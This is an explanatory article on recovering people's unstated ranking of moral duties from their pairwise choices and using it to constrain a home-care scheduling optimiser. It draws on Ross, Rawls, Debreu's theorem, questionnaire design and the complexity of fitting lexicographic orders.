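# Recovering an unstated ranking of duties from people's choices, and making an optimiser obey it

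## Duties, rankings and what a choice can reveal

A ranking of duties sets which moral requirements take priority when they conflict. For example, a carer who has promised to arrive at nine may come across an injured stranger at ten to nine, or a patient may refuse a treatment that would probably save her life. People settle such conflicts every day, but few could write down how they rank their duties. Researchers in preference learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for the model that best explains a set of observed choices, try to infer the ranking from those choices. Developers can then build it into a computer system whose main job is something else, such as filling a timetable, to limit what the system may do in that job.

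A duty here is a moral requirement that counts for or against an option and that another duty can outrank. Stakeholders are the people whose choices serve as evidence of the ranking. Philosophers disagree about whether duties have a fixed order, and the answer affects what form a recovered ranking could take.

### Ross's duties and Rawls's principles

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of duties that outrank one another case by case. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) rejected two simpler theories: Kant's, on which duties such as keeping promises never yield to duties such as relieving distress, and G. E. Moore's, on which the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross argued instead that an act has many morally significant features, each of which creates what he called a prima facie duty. Keeping a promise counts in an act's favour, injuring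 someone counts against it, and what a person actually ought to do depends on all such features together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) reconstructs his final list as five duties: fidelity to promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, beneficence, and non-maleficence (not harming others).

Two of Ross's cases show that the order of beneficence and fidelity can reverse. Beneficence takes priority when someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but must break the promise to help the victims of an accident. Fidelity takes priority when keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B. Ross thought the promise should stand in that case, and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it.

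Ross held that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence and that promises normally come before doing good, but he denied that anyone could lay down general rules for comparing duties. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, describes this as a midway position, on which the weaker duty starts with a handicap that it can still overcome. He also points out that many of Ross's examples need no such handicap. If killing one person would save one other, the good and the harm roughly cancel, and the separate duty not to harm decides the matter. On a stronger reading, no amount of good can outweigh the gravest instances of a duty. McNaughton finds that unattractive for promises and more plausible for killing an innocent child. If he is right about the child, a duty could have strict priority over part of its range, meaning that no gain on a lower duty makes up for a loss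 on it, and ordinary weight over the rest. It is still an open question whether Ross can coherently call some duties more binding than others. Robinson (2010), in *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?*, defends a reading on which he can.

The usual complaint is that this leaves a person in a real conflict with only intuition to go on. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) objected that a person can then rationalise anything by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest. They set out to have a program learn a decision principle over duties like Ross's. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, had made the related criticism that a theory that lists principles but gives no account of how to weigh them is "half a conception".

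Rawls's remedy was to put the principles in what he called a lexical order, short for lexicographical, like the order of words in a dictionary. A person satisfies the first principle before moving on to the second, and the second before the third. The principles are not balanced against each other, because an earlier one has, as he put it, "absolute weight" with respect to the later ones. Rawls put equal liberty first, ahead of the principle that governs social and economic inequalities. He also saw that later principles come into play only if people can fully satisfy the earlier ones. If the principle of utility came first, no later principle would ever apply, because there is always more good to produce.

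A follower of Ross can reply, with an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a massive benefit for the worst-off might justify a trivial violation of someone's rights. Rawls partly concedes the point. He writes that a lexical order cannot in general be strictly correct, and recommends it as an approximation that may be illuminating under special conditions. It seems sensible to treat any fixed ranking inferred from a person's choices the same way, because it may describe her well across the cases in which she made those choices but fail badly in extreme ones.

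### A planner with three duties

Suppose a home-care agency uses a program, the planner, to choose each day's plan of visits. The planner's task objective, the quantity it is meant to maximise, is the number of visits completed. Three duties also apply to the plans. Safety is the duty not to expose clients or carers to harm, consent is the duty to respect what clients have refused, and punctuality is the duty to come at the agreed time. Safety and punctuality correspond to Ross's non-maleficence and fidelity. Consent is closer to respect for autonomy, which writers on medical ethics added to duties taken from Ross's list, as Anderson and colleagues note. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 3 on each duty, where 0 means that the plan fails the duty outright and 3 that it meets it fully. A plan written as (3, 1, 2) scores 3 on safety, 1 on consent and 2 on punctuality.

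The number of completed visits is not one of the duties. A planner that maximises only this number will select 42 visits at (1, 0, 3) over 38 visits at (3, 3, 2), and the agency needs the ranking to prevent that.

Number the duties from the top of the ranking down, and write *a*ᵢ for the score of plan *a* on duty *i*. Under the lexicographic rule, plan *a* beats plan *b* if and only if there is some duty *i* such that

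*a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ, and *a*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ for every *j* < *i*.

The lexicographic rule compares two plans on the first duty and moves to the next only if they tie. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, use the same definition for the order they try to recover from choices. It differs slightly from Rawls's wording, because Rawls moves on when the first principle is fully met, while the lexicographic rule moves on when neither option does better on it. For example, if two plans both score 1 on safety, they meet that duty badly, but the rule still goes on to compare them on consent.

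The lexicographic rule has several alternatives, which can be compared using plan A at (3, 1, 1) and plan B at (2, 3, 3). Safety ranks above consent, and consent above punctuality, unless the table gives another order.

| Rule | How it compares two plans | A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | The first duty on which they differ decides | A, by one point of safety |
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a fixed weight and add | With weights 3, 2 and 1, B by 15 to 12 |
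| Rule with thresholds | As the lexicographic rule, but differences below a set size count as ties | If one point of safety is too small to count, B on consent |
| Partial ranking | Only some pairs of duties have an order | If safety and consent have none, no verdict |
| Conditional ranking | The order depends on the facts of the case | A if the client cannot decide for herself, B if she can (safety leads in the first case, consent in the second) |

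The weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one duty make up for any loss on another, whereas the lexicographic rule never lets a gain on a lower duty make up for a loss on a higher one. This is the difference between a heavy weight and a strict priority. Adding a threshold, the smallest difference that a person treats as a difference, can make the lexicographic rule inconsistent. Suppose safety ranks above consent, safety differences count from two points up, and consent differences count from one. Three equally punctual plans have safety and consent scores of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The second beats the first on consent, the third beats the second on consent, and the first beats the third on safety, so the preferences form a cycle. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar example.

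It is an open question which of these forms fits how people handle duties. Anderson and colleagues did not know whether duties form a partial order, or even whether the relation between them is transitive, and they thought fixed weights were too crude to capture that relation.

### Why one number is not always enough

Optimisers usually work with a single number per option. Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, showed that a lexicographic ranking cannot in general be converted into such numbers. If there are two duties and their scores can be any real numbers, the options fill a plane, and no real-valued function *u* on that plane gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the lexicographic rule prefers it.

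The argument is short. Suppose there were such a function.

1. For every value *x* of the first score, the option (*x*, 1) beats (*x*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0). Between these two numbers lies an interval of some positive length, which belongs to *x*.
2. If *z* is greater than *x*, then (*z*, 0) beats (*x*, 1), however small the gap between *z* and *x*. So the interval for *z* lies wholly above the interval for *x*, and no two intervals overlap.
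3. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number. Pick one from each, and every real number *x* has a rational number of its own.
4. There are more real numbers than rational ones, because the rationals can be put in a numbered list and the reals cannot. So the function *u* does not exist.

Rawls mentions a weaker result, that no continuous function can represent a lexicographic order over two duties. Debreu's result rules out discontinuous functions too. Restricting the plane to a small square does not help, because even a short interval of the number line contains uncountably many points. In the terminology of *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024), the order is not perfectly separable, which means that no countable set of options contains, for every two options ranked unequally, one ranked between them or level with either.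 The problem also extends beyond two duties. Hüyük and colleagues note that a lexicographic order over *k* + 1 real-valued scores cannot be reduced to one over *k*.

With finitely many options, the argument fails at step 4 because there are only finitely many intervals to fit in. One can list the options from worst to best and number them. The planner's three scores allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the formula 16 × safety + 4 × consent + punctuality numbers them from 0 to 63 in lexicographic order. One point of safety adds 16, which is more than the 15 that the other two duties can contribute together. The formula is a weighted sum, so on a coarse scale, steep enough weights reproduce a strict ranking exactly, and no choice among these 64 combinations could distinguish the two. Debreu's theorem starts to matter when the scores are continuous quantities, such as minutes late or the probability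 of a fall.

### What one choice rules out

Rawls compares a person's sense of justice to a speaker's sense of grammar. Native speakers recognise a well-formed sentence without being able to state the rules, and a linguist reconstructs the rules from the sentences they accept and reject. Choices between plans can likewise be used to reconstruct a person's unstated ranking of duties.

Say a care coordinator, one of the stakeholders, has to choose between two plans that complete the same number of visits. Plan C sends an unsteady client the only carer trained to lift her, a man she has said she does not want in the house. Plan D sends a carer she likes who lacks that training. On safety, consent and punctuality, in that order, C scores (3, 1, 2) and D scores (1, 3, 2). This is a conflict question, a choice between two options that are each better on a different duty. The three duties can be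 ranked in six orders. If the coordinator strictly follows one of them and picks C, her choice rules out the three that put consent above safety. Three remain: safety, consent, punctuality; safety, punctuality, consent; and punctuality, safety, consent. Her choice doesn't show where punctuality ranks, because the plans tie on it.

If plan D is made slightly more punctual, at (1, 3, 3), the plans no longer tie on any duty, so the coordinator's choice depends only on which duty she ranks first. Picking C would reveal more about her ranking, because it would mean that safety comes first and leave only two possible orders, while picking D would show only that safety does not come first and leave four.

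All of this assumes that she follows a strict ranking. If she weighs the duties instead, her choice of C in the original pair shows only that a point of safety matters more to her than a point of consent. If her ranking is conditional, her choice shows only what she does for clients like this one. A single slip of attention would also lead to the wrong inference, which is why fitting a ranking to many answers, some of them inconsistent, is a separate problem.

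Choices in which the duties don't conflict reveal nothing about their ranking. If the coordinator chooses between (3, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1), all six orders favour the first plan, as does every weighted sum with positive weights, so even a thousand such choices would not rule out any of the orders. (Picking the second plan would suggest a mistake, or a concern that none of the scores records.) An agency may therefore learn less about its ranking than it hopes from years of approved schedules, since many of them probably won because they were better all round. Even when duties do conflict, the lower-ranked ones seldom decide the choice. If scores were spread evenly and independently, two plans picked at random would tie on the first duty one time in four, and on the first two duties one time in sixteen.

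### What people choose, what they endorse and what is right

The coordinator may not endorse a ranking even if it fits every choice she makes. Hüyük and colleagues observe that people do not always act well, even by their own judgement. Perhaps towards the end of a shift she lets punctuality override consent, because late visits bring angry phone calls and ignored refusals mostly do not. A ranking recovered from those hours would describe her choices accurately, but she might be dismayed to see it.

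Rawls sets aside judgements that people make with hesitation, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, and calls the rest considered judgements. This would exclude the coordinator's late-shift choices. Considered judgements are not final either, since a person who sees an attractive account of her own principles may revise some of her judgements to fit it, especially if she can explain why the earlier ones were wrong. She reaches what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium when she has weighed the rival accounts and has either changed her judgements or kept them. The ranking she endorses is the one that matches her judgements at that point, which may not be the one that best fits her original choices. So whoever recovers a ranking has to show it to the stakeholder, along with the cases where it gives uncomfortable answers, and ask whether she accepts it.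 This check can also go wrong, because a neat order of three words is easy to agree to and, as Rawls allows, the starting point and the course of reflection may affect where a person ends up.

Endorsing a ranking does not make it right. If every coordinator in the agency put punctuality above consent after long reflection, the clients whose refusals they ignored would still have a legitimate grievance. Ross and Rawls would both reject the idea that a duty comes first because one agency's staff ranked it first, although they disagree about what makes a principle correct. Ross treated the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science, but added that some of these convictions turn out to be illusory and that nobody is ever certain of her duty in a particular case. Rawls held that the principles of justice are those that people would choose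 in the original position, an imagined situation in which they must agree on terms for judging their claims on one another.

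## Designing the choice questions

### Whom to ask

An agency that questions only its coordinators will recover the coordinators' ranking, and the clients whose refusals they override will have no say in it. Coordinators know the cases and make these choices every day, but clients and their families live with the results, and carers run some of the risks. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, collected moral judgements to help decide who gets priority in a kidney exchange, where patients swap willing but incompatible donors. They thought a real exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, but doubted that medical training helps anyone judge how much it matters that a patient has small children. Similarly, a physiotherapist may be the best person to score how dangerous a lift is but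 have no special authority on whether safety outranks consent.

Freedman and colleagues recruited their own respondents online, as a proof of concept, and pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises this pooling because the answers varied greatly from person to person. If half the stakeholders always put safety first and the other half always put consent first, the pooled answers would look like those of one person who switched between the two. Fitting each person's ranking separately and combining the rankings afterwards is safer, but each person then has to answer enough questions to reveal her own ranking.

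### Listing the duties

Researchers can write the list of duties themselves or ask the stakeholders for it. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not. Age came up 80 times as something that should count, health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The researchers kept the top three and dropped dependants. An open question keeps the researchers' own ideas out of the list, but people list only what comes to mind. Freedman and colleagues suspected that many more people would have accepted criminal record as relevant if asked about it directly. They also mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

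In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, recruited online, between January and July 2024. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer began with an open question about which facts about a patient should and should not count, then went through a list of further ones. At least 12 of the 20 considered a patient's dependants relevant. The samples and wording differ too much for a direct comparison with Freedman's 18 mentions, but it seems that a duty can matter to people who would not have thought to name it.

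Leaving a duty off the list distorts the rest of the ranking. Suppose privacy is missing, and a coordinator rejects a plan because it sends a client's next-door neighbour to bathe him. Her choice will look like support for whichever listed duty the other plan met better. But every added duty means more questions and more to read in each. A reasonable compromise is to ask people an open question about which duties matter, then prompt them with specific ones, and cut only those that hardly anyone defends when prompted.

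Some moral requirements don't fit on such a list. A coordinator may want late visits shared out over the month, so that the same few clients aren't always left waiting. Comparing two plans for a single Tuesday can't show whether that happens, because it depends on the plans for all the other days. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call such priorities inseparable. They prove that the most strongly inseparable ones can't be detected from answers about single cases, even if the researcher knows that they might exist, so an agency has to ask about them in words.

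### Scoring each duty

The interviews also bear on how to score the duties. After discussing what should count, the interviewer showed each participant three pairs of patients and asked who in each pair should get the kidney, and why. Six features described each patient: years of life expected from the transplant, number of dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The first pair was tailored to the participant. The other two were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study, where people had often changed their answers to them. In these interviews, 14 of 20 participants chose patient A in one of the shared pairs, and 12 of 20 did in the other. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently and grouped the codes into themes with their colleagues.

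Half the participants did not take the numbers at face value. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. One of them said the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do, so she would not weigh one case against the other. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Seven ignored small differences, one of whom disregarded a two-year gap in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year gap in life expectancy.

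People also combined the features in different ways. One participant looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close, which is the lexicographic rule with a threshold. In hard cases, however, the same participant was one of four who gave each patient points and compared the totals. Eight people used a single prominent feature when the choice was hard. Two said that child dependants matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young enough to be likely to have young children, so for them the importance of one feature depended on another. When the interviewer described five strategies, most participants said that adding up weighted features best matched their approach, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

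Each person made only three choices, which is too few to test whether people follow the rules they describe. Keswani and colleagues also report that participants often confused their own method with the policy they would recommend. The sample was small and fairly young, with nobody over 53. So the interviews are good evidence of which kinds of rule a questionnaire should be able to detect, but they only weakly indicate how common each kind is.

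A badly chosen scale can misrepresent a person's priorities. Suppose a questionnaire records the number of dependants, and someone who follows the none-or-some rule compares a patient with one dependant to a patient with three. She treats them as tied on dependants and decides on another factor. A model that gives every dependant the same weight will estimate that dependants matter little to her, even though they may come first. A scale with only "none" and "some" would describe her correctly, but it would miss the distinctions made by someone who counts each dependant. Analysts can merge the steps of a fine scale later but can't split those of a coarse one, so they should usually record the raw quantity, such as minutes late, and ask each person what difference she would notice.

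Giving each attribute more values quickly multiplies the possible questions. Freedman and colleagues gave each of their three attributes two values, for instance 30 or 70 years old. That made eight patient profiles and 28 pairs, few enough for each of 289 participants to judge every one. The larger of the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used five features with four to six values each. Those values allow 2,880 profiles and over four million pairs, so a designer has to choose which pairs to ask about.

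Each score should come with a description. A 1 on consent, for instance, might mean that the client refused this particular carer but agreed to the visit. Without a description, two coordinators may picture quite different wrongs and seem to disagree about the ranking.

### Invented pairs, rankings and records

All three kidney studies used invented pairs. The designer controls every score, so she can ask about conflicts that seldom happen in practice. People also answer quickly. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, the median time for each repeated pair was five to seven seconds. But the answers have no consequences for the people giving them, so a coordinator can sacrifice punctuality on a screen without having to take an angry phone call afterwards.

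Each screen yields more information if it asks the person to rank several plans instead of choosing between two. A ranking of four plans implies six pairwise choices, but it carries less information than five separate yes-or-no answers, which could distinguish 32 cases, because four plans have only 24 possible rankings. The person still has to make the comparisons in her head, and *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) notes that, for preferences of unrestricted form, the number of comparisons needed to sort *m* options grows in proportion to *m* log *m*. She may therefore rank the top and bottom of a long list carefully and guess in the middle.

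Records of past decisions, such as transplant records, reflect choices with real consequences and take up none of the stakeholders' time. But an agency's files rarely show which plans the coordinator turned down, and the plan she picked may reflect staff shortages as much as her view of the duties. Choosing the pairs of plans to compare also has a mathematical advantage. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies a person who decides by weighted sum. If the pairs come from a source the researcher doesn't control, the researcher can efficiently learn to predict the person's answers to further pairs from that source. For many such sources, however, the weights can't be recovered without strong extra assumptions, even if the person never makes a mistake. A researcher who picks the pairs can also recover the weights.

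The agency needs the ranking itself because an optimiser is likely to find plans that nobody considered. Predicting choices like those in the records would be enough if the planner proposed only the kinds of plan that coordinators used to consider. The records are probably more useful for finding out which conflicts come up, and for checking a ranking that the agency obtained by asking people.

### Building a conflict question

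The tailored pair in the interviews is a good template for a conflict question. A short script took two features that the participant had called relevant and generated two patients who differed only on those, with one feature favouring each patient. For example, patient A might have three dependants and one year on the waiting list, and patient B no dependants and seven years. The same recipe works for the planner:

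1. Pick two duties, say consent and punctuality.
2. Make one plan better on consent and the other better on punctuality, by margins that the coordinator would notice.
3. Give both plans the same score on every other duty, and the same number of completed visits. If one plan completes fewer visits, she may be choosing on that.
4. Vary which plan appears on the left and the order in which the duties appear on the screen.

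Two plans that score (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3) on safety, consent and punctuality meet these conditions. The shared safety score should be an ordinary one, because a coordinator who finds both plans intolerable has no good reason to pick either. If her ranking might depend on the client, the designer has to ask her about the same conflict again with a different type of client.

A few questions without a conflict are useful as checks. Boerstler and colleagues included two pairs per session in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life, and discarded the session if a participant gave that patient the kidney. They also repeated some pairs because answers vary. Testing whether a priority is strict requires more questions, with unequal margins.

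Most of their other pairs had randomly chosen values, which is a common and convenient way to fill a questionnaire. It wastes many answers if the aim is to recover a ranking. Suppose scores from 0 to 3 are equally likely and independent. On any one duty, the first plan does at least as well as the second with probability 10/16, or 5/8. With three duties, the chance that one plan is at least as good as the other on all of them is

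2 × (5/8)³ − (1/4)³ ≈ 0.47,

where the last term avoids counting complete ties twice. So nearly half of all random pairs contain no conflict and reveal nothing about the ranking.

With five duties, the share of pairs without a conflict falls to 19 per cent, but the top duties then decide almost every choice. The order of the two lowest duties affects a strict ranker's choice only if the plans tie on the first three duties, which happens in 1 pair in 64, and one plan is better on the fourth duty while the other is better on the fifth, which happens in 9 pairs in 32. Both conditions hold in 9 pairs in 2,048. A designer who draws pairs at random would need about 228, on average, to get the answer that one constructed question provides.

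### How many answers it takes

Suppose the agency adds two duties to its list, privacy and continuity (the duty to keep sending carers the client knows). Five duties have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings. Each choice between two plans has two possible answers, so six choices can produce at most 64 different patterns of answers, and seven at most 128. Telling all 120 rankings apart therefore takes at least seven choices in the worst case. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) states the general principle that each comparison yields at most one bit of information, so the number of comparisons must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rankings.

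Seven are also enough, if each question depends on the answers so far:

1. Set safety against consent in one question, and punctuality against privacy in another. Say that safety and privacy win.
2. Set the two winners against each other. If safety wins, the order so far is safety, privacy, punctuality, with consent somewhere below safety.
3. Place continuity in that order of three. Compare it with privacy, the middle duty, and then with safety or punctuality depending on the answer. That makes five questions.
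4. Place consent among the duties that rank below safety. There are at most three of them, so two more questions suffice, again starting in the middle.

The method assumes that the coordinator has a strict, fixed ranking and makes no mistakes when answering. It cannot detect a mistake, because it never asks a question whose answer the earlier answers already imply.

An alternative is to ask about all ten pairs of duties in a fixed list. A fixed list of such questions has to include every pair. If it left out consent against privacy, and those two turned out to be neighbours in her ranking, the other nine answers would be the same whichever came first. The three extra questions give some protection against a mistaken answer. One reversed answer produces another consistent ranking only if the two duties are neighbours, which is true of four of the ten pairs. For the other six, it creates a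 cycle, such as safety over consent, consent over privacy and privacy over safety, and the researcher can go back and ask about it. For five duties, all ten questions seem well worth the time. For ten duties, the full list grows to 45 questions, while the theoretical minimum is 22.

Randomly drawn questions need a different calculation, which gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the answers are free of error and the researcher keeps any ranking that fits all of them. Call a ranking bad if it would get more than 10 per cent of new questions wrong, where the new questions come from the same source as the old. A bad ranking agrees with any one answer with probability below 0.9, and with *n* independent ones with probability below 0.9ⁿ, which is less than e^(−0.1*n*). There are fewer than 120 bad rankings, so the chance that any of them fits all the answers is below 120 × e^(−0.1*n*). To keep this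 at or below 5 per cent, or 1/20, it is enough that

*n* ≥ (ln 120 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 77.8.

So 78 answers guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a ranking that wrongly predicts the answers to at most 10 per cent of new questions. Fewer answers may be enough. But the guarantee covers only prediction, and a ranking can predict well even with two duties in the wrong order. If the scores are spread as in the last example, there is a 71 per cent chance that none of the 78 answers gives any information about the order of the two lowest duties. The planner might still meet a case where the right choice depends on their order.

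### Letting earlier answers choose later questions

The seven-question sort is a simple case of active learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to pick the question expected to be most informative. To pick well, the program needs a model of how the person decides. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when that model is wrong. They simulated people who chose between cases with 3 to 15 features, asked each one between 5 and 50 questions, and compared two adaptive methods with random questioning. One method picked the pair for which its current model's prediction was closest to even odds. The other, a Bayesian method, kept a range of plausible models and picked the pair whose answer was expected to best distinguish between them. They scored each method by how many of 1,000 further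 choices its fitted model predicted correctly.

While a simulated person kept to one weighted sum, both adaptive methods did better than random questions. The advantage shrank or vanished in several other conditions:

| What was different about the simulated person | How adaptive questioning compared with random |
|---|---|
| Her weights changed partway through | With 5 features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and pulled ahead; with 10 features and a late change, both methods were often no better or worse |
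| She used if-then rules, but the program assumed a weighted sum | No better or worse with few features; the Bayesian method was slightly better with many |
| She used features the program did not know about | The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage |
| Her answers were noisy, but her weights were stable | The Bayesian method kept its advantage |
| Her weights varied from one question to the next | Almost no advantage |

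These were simulations, so they can't show how often real stakeholders resemble each row. But the same group's interviews give reason to take the second and third rows seriously, because interviewees described if-then rules and asked for information that the profiles left out.

A wrong model can lead the program to ask the wrong questions. Suppose a coordinator puts consent first for clients who can decide for themselves and safety first for those who can't, while the program assumes one fixed ranking. If its early questions happen to be about clients who can decide for themselves, it will infer that consent outranks safety and stop asking about that pair. It may then never ask about the cases that would have shown the mistake, some of which a random questionnaire would have included.

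A program can also be built on a wrong assumption about how people answer when they are torn. Flanigan and Si simulated an adaptive learner that assumed people always decide by weighted sum, with some noise. The simulated people departed from this whenever two strong considerations clashed or none was strong enough to matter. They then decided by tossing a coin, by following their most important feature that favoured either option, or by picking the candidate most like themselves. The total error in the recovered weights was between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest error possible. When people fell back on their most important feature, the learner overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs, so a forced choice can make someone who weighs duties look more like someone who ranks them strictly. On a typical decision, the loss from these errors was at most 2.6 per cent of the difference between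 the best and worst options. On the worst decision, it was between 17 and 39 per cent of the largest such difference. The worst-case loss ought to worry an agency more, because an optimiser may well steer towards cases where the model is wrong.

One remedy is to let people answer "undecided". Flanigan and Si found in simulations that this can considerably reduce the number of questions, as long as the program uses those answers. An undecided answer is informative because it indicates that neither option has a clear advantage. However, some stakeholders may use it to avoid hard questions, and if a coordinator is undecided whenever safety conflicts with consent, the agency won't learn how to rank the two. She may have no ranking, in which case a forced answer would have hidden that.

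Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a person's early answers if her views are still settling, and allowing the program a wider range of models. Both remedies work best if the designer already knows what is likely to go wrong. An easier safeguard is to write some of the conflict questions in advance, covering every pair of duties and several kinds of client, and not use the answers to fit the ranking. If the fitted ranking often mispredicts those answers, asking more adaptive questions is unlikely to help until the model is changed.

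## Finding one fixed ranking that fits the answers

Once a coordinator has answered the conflict questions, an analyst can look for the ranking behind her answers. The simplest assumption is that she applies one strict ranking to every case. The analyst writes each answer as a row of differences, subtracting the rejected plan's scores from the chosen plan's. If the coordinator chose a plan scoring (3, 1, 1) over one scoring (2, 3, 2), the row is (+1, −2, −1), because the chosen plan was one point better on safety, two points worse on consent and one point worse on punctuality.

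Only the signs of the differences matter under the lexicographic rule. A ranking fits an answer if the first nonzero difference, reading from the top duty down, is positive, and doesn't fit if that difference is negative.

### Building the ranking from the top

Suppose the coordinator has given three answers.

| Answer | Safety | Consent | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
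| 3 | +1 | 0 | −3 |

A greedy procedure, which makes the best-looking choice at each step and never goes back on it, fills in the ranking from the top:

1. Find a duty that never counts against a chosen plan, which means a column with no minus sign, and put it first.
2. Cross out every answer in which that duty has a plus sign. It has decided those answers, and no lower duty can change the result.
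3. Repeat with the remaining duties and answers, until every duty has a place or every remaining column contains a minus sign.

Only the safety column in the table has no minus sign, so safety goes first and decides answers 1 and 3. In the remaining answer, answer 2, consent has a plus sign and punctuality a minus sign, so consent comes second and punctuality third. No other ranking fits, because only one duty qualified at each step. If some ranking fits all the answers and two duties qualify at the same step, either can go next. The procedure therefore also shows whether the answers allow only one ranking.

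If some ranking fits all the answers, the procedure finds one without ever reconsidering an early choice. The top duty in a ranking that fits can't have a minus sign anywhere in its column, so at least one duty qualifies for first place. The procedure might pick another qualifying duty, say consent, which that ranking puts third. Moving consent to the top gives a ranking that still fits. Consent's column has no minus signs, so it correctly decides every answer in which the plans differ on consent. In the other answers the plans tie on consent, so the remaining duties decide them as before. The same argument applies to each later place.

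Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved this guarantee in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* for attributes that an option either has or lacks. Wilson and George (2024) extended the argument in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* to a wider class of statements, including "this is at least as good as that" and comparisons that mention only some of the attributes. The procedure is also fast. Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) note in *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* that its running time grows with the number of answers times the square of the number of attributes, so ten duties and 1,000 answers need roughly 100,000 elementary steps.

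The greedy procedure has to cross out the decided answers, because ranking the duties by their success rates over all the answers can miss a ranking that fits. A duty's success rate is how often it favours the chosen plan when the plans differ on it. Psychologists have studied ranking by this rate under the name "take-the-best". Schmitt and Martignon give four choices on which it fails, which translate into these differences on safety, consent and punctuality: (0, +1, −1), (+1, −1, 0), (+1, −1, +1) and (0, +1, +1). Safety favours the chosen plan both times the plans differ on it, punctuality two times out of three, and consent two times out of four. Take-the-best therefore ranks punctuality second and gets (0, +1, −1) wrong. Both of consent's failures are in answers that safety has already decided, so the greedy procedure crosses those out, ranks consent second and fits all four answers.

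### When no ranking fits every answer

Now suppose the coordinator gives a fourth answer, (−1, +2, 0), giving up one point of safety to gain two of consent. Every column now contains a minus sign, so the procedure stops at the first step. No ranking can fit all four answers, because whichever duty is ranked first, at least one answer goes against it.

Answers 1 and 4 contradict each other. In answer 1, safety is the only duty that favours the chosen plan, so safety must come first. Answer 4 requires consent to rank above safety. The ranking safety, consent, punctuality fits every answer except 4, and the ranking consent, safety, punctuality fits every answer except 1. The other four rankings each fail to fit at least two answers. With a longer list, the analyst can locate a contradiction by leaving out one answer at a time and rerunning the procedure.

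The best response is to show the coordinator both answers and ask about them. No positive weights fit both answers, because the two rows add up to (0, 0, −1), and any positive weights give that a negative sum. So she made a mistake, changed her mind or responded to something about the clients that the scores leave out.

If nobody can ask her, the usual fallback is to look for the ranking with the fewest misses. This is computationally hard in general. Schmitt and Martignon proved that, given a list of choices and a number *k*, it is NP-complete to decide whether some order of the attributes misses at most *k* of the choices. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their proof uses attributes with two values, which are a special case of finer scales such as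 0 to 3, so the problem is no easier with finer scales.

Schmitt and Martignon showed that the problem stays NP-complete even when all the choices agree with a single complete order of the options, as they might for someone who weighs the duties with perfect consistency. It also stays hard when each question is a choice between just two duties. Each answer is then like an arrow from one duty to another, and the task is to delete as few arrows as possible so that the rest form no cycles.

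However, the hardness result depends on *k* being part of the input. Yaman and colleagues overstate it when they say that it is hard to keep the misses down to a constant number. To check whether some ranking misses at most two of 50 answers, an analyst can leave out each pair of answers in turn and run the greedy procedure on the other 48. That takes 1,225 runs, which a computer can do quickly. The number of runs becomes unmanageable only if the permitted number of misses grows with the number of answers.

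Unless P = NP, no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can always keep the number of misses within a fixed multiple of the minimum, however large the multiple. The greedy procedure can still run on inconsistent answers if it picks the duty with the fewest minus signs at each step. Schmitt and Martignon proved that it then makes at most *n* times the minimum number of misses, where *n* is the number of duties, and that in some cases it makes at least *n*/2 times the minimum.

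A small version of their bad case has five duties and six answers. Continuity has a plus sign in four answers and a minus sign in the other two. In each of the four, a different one of the other duties has a minus sign. All other differences are zero. Continuity has two minus signs and every other duty has one, so the procedure ranks continuity last and misses all six answers, whereas ranking it first would have missed only two.

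### Exact search and genetic search

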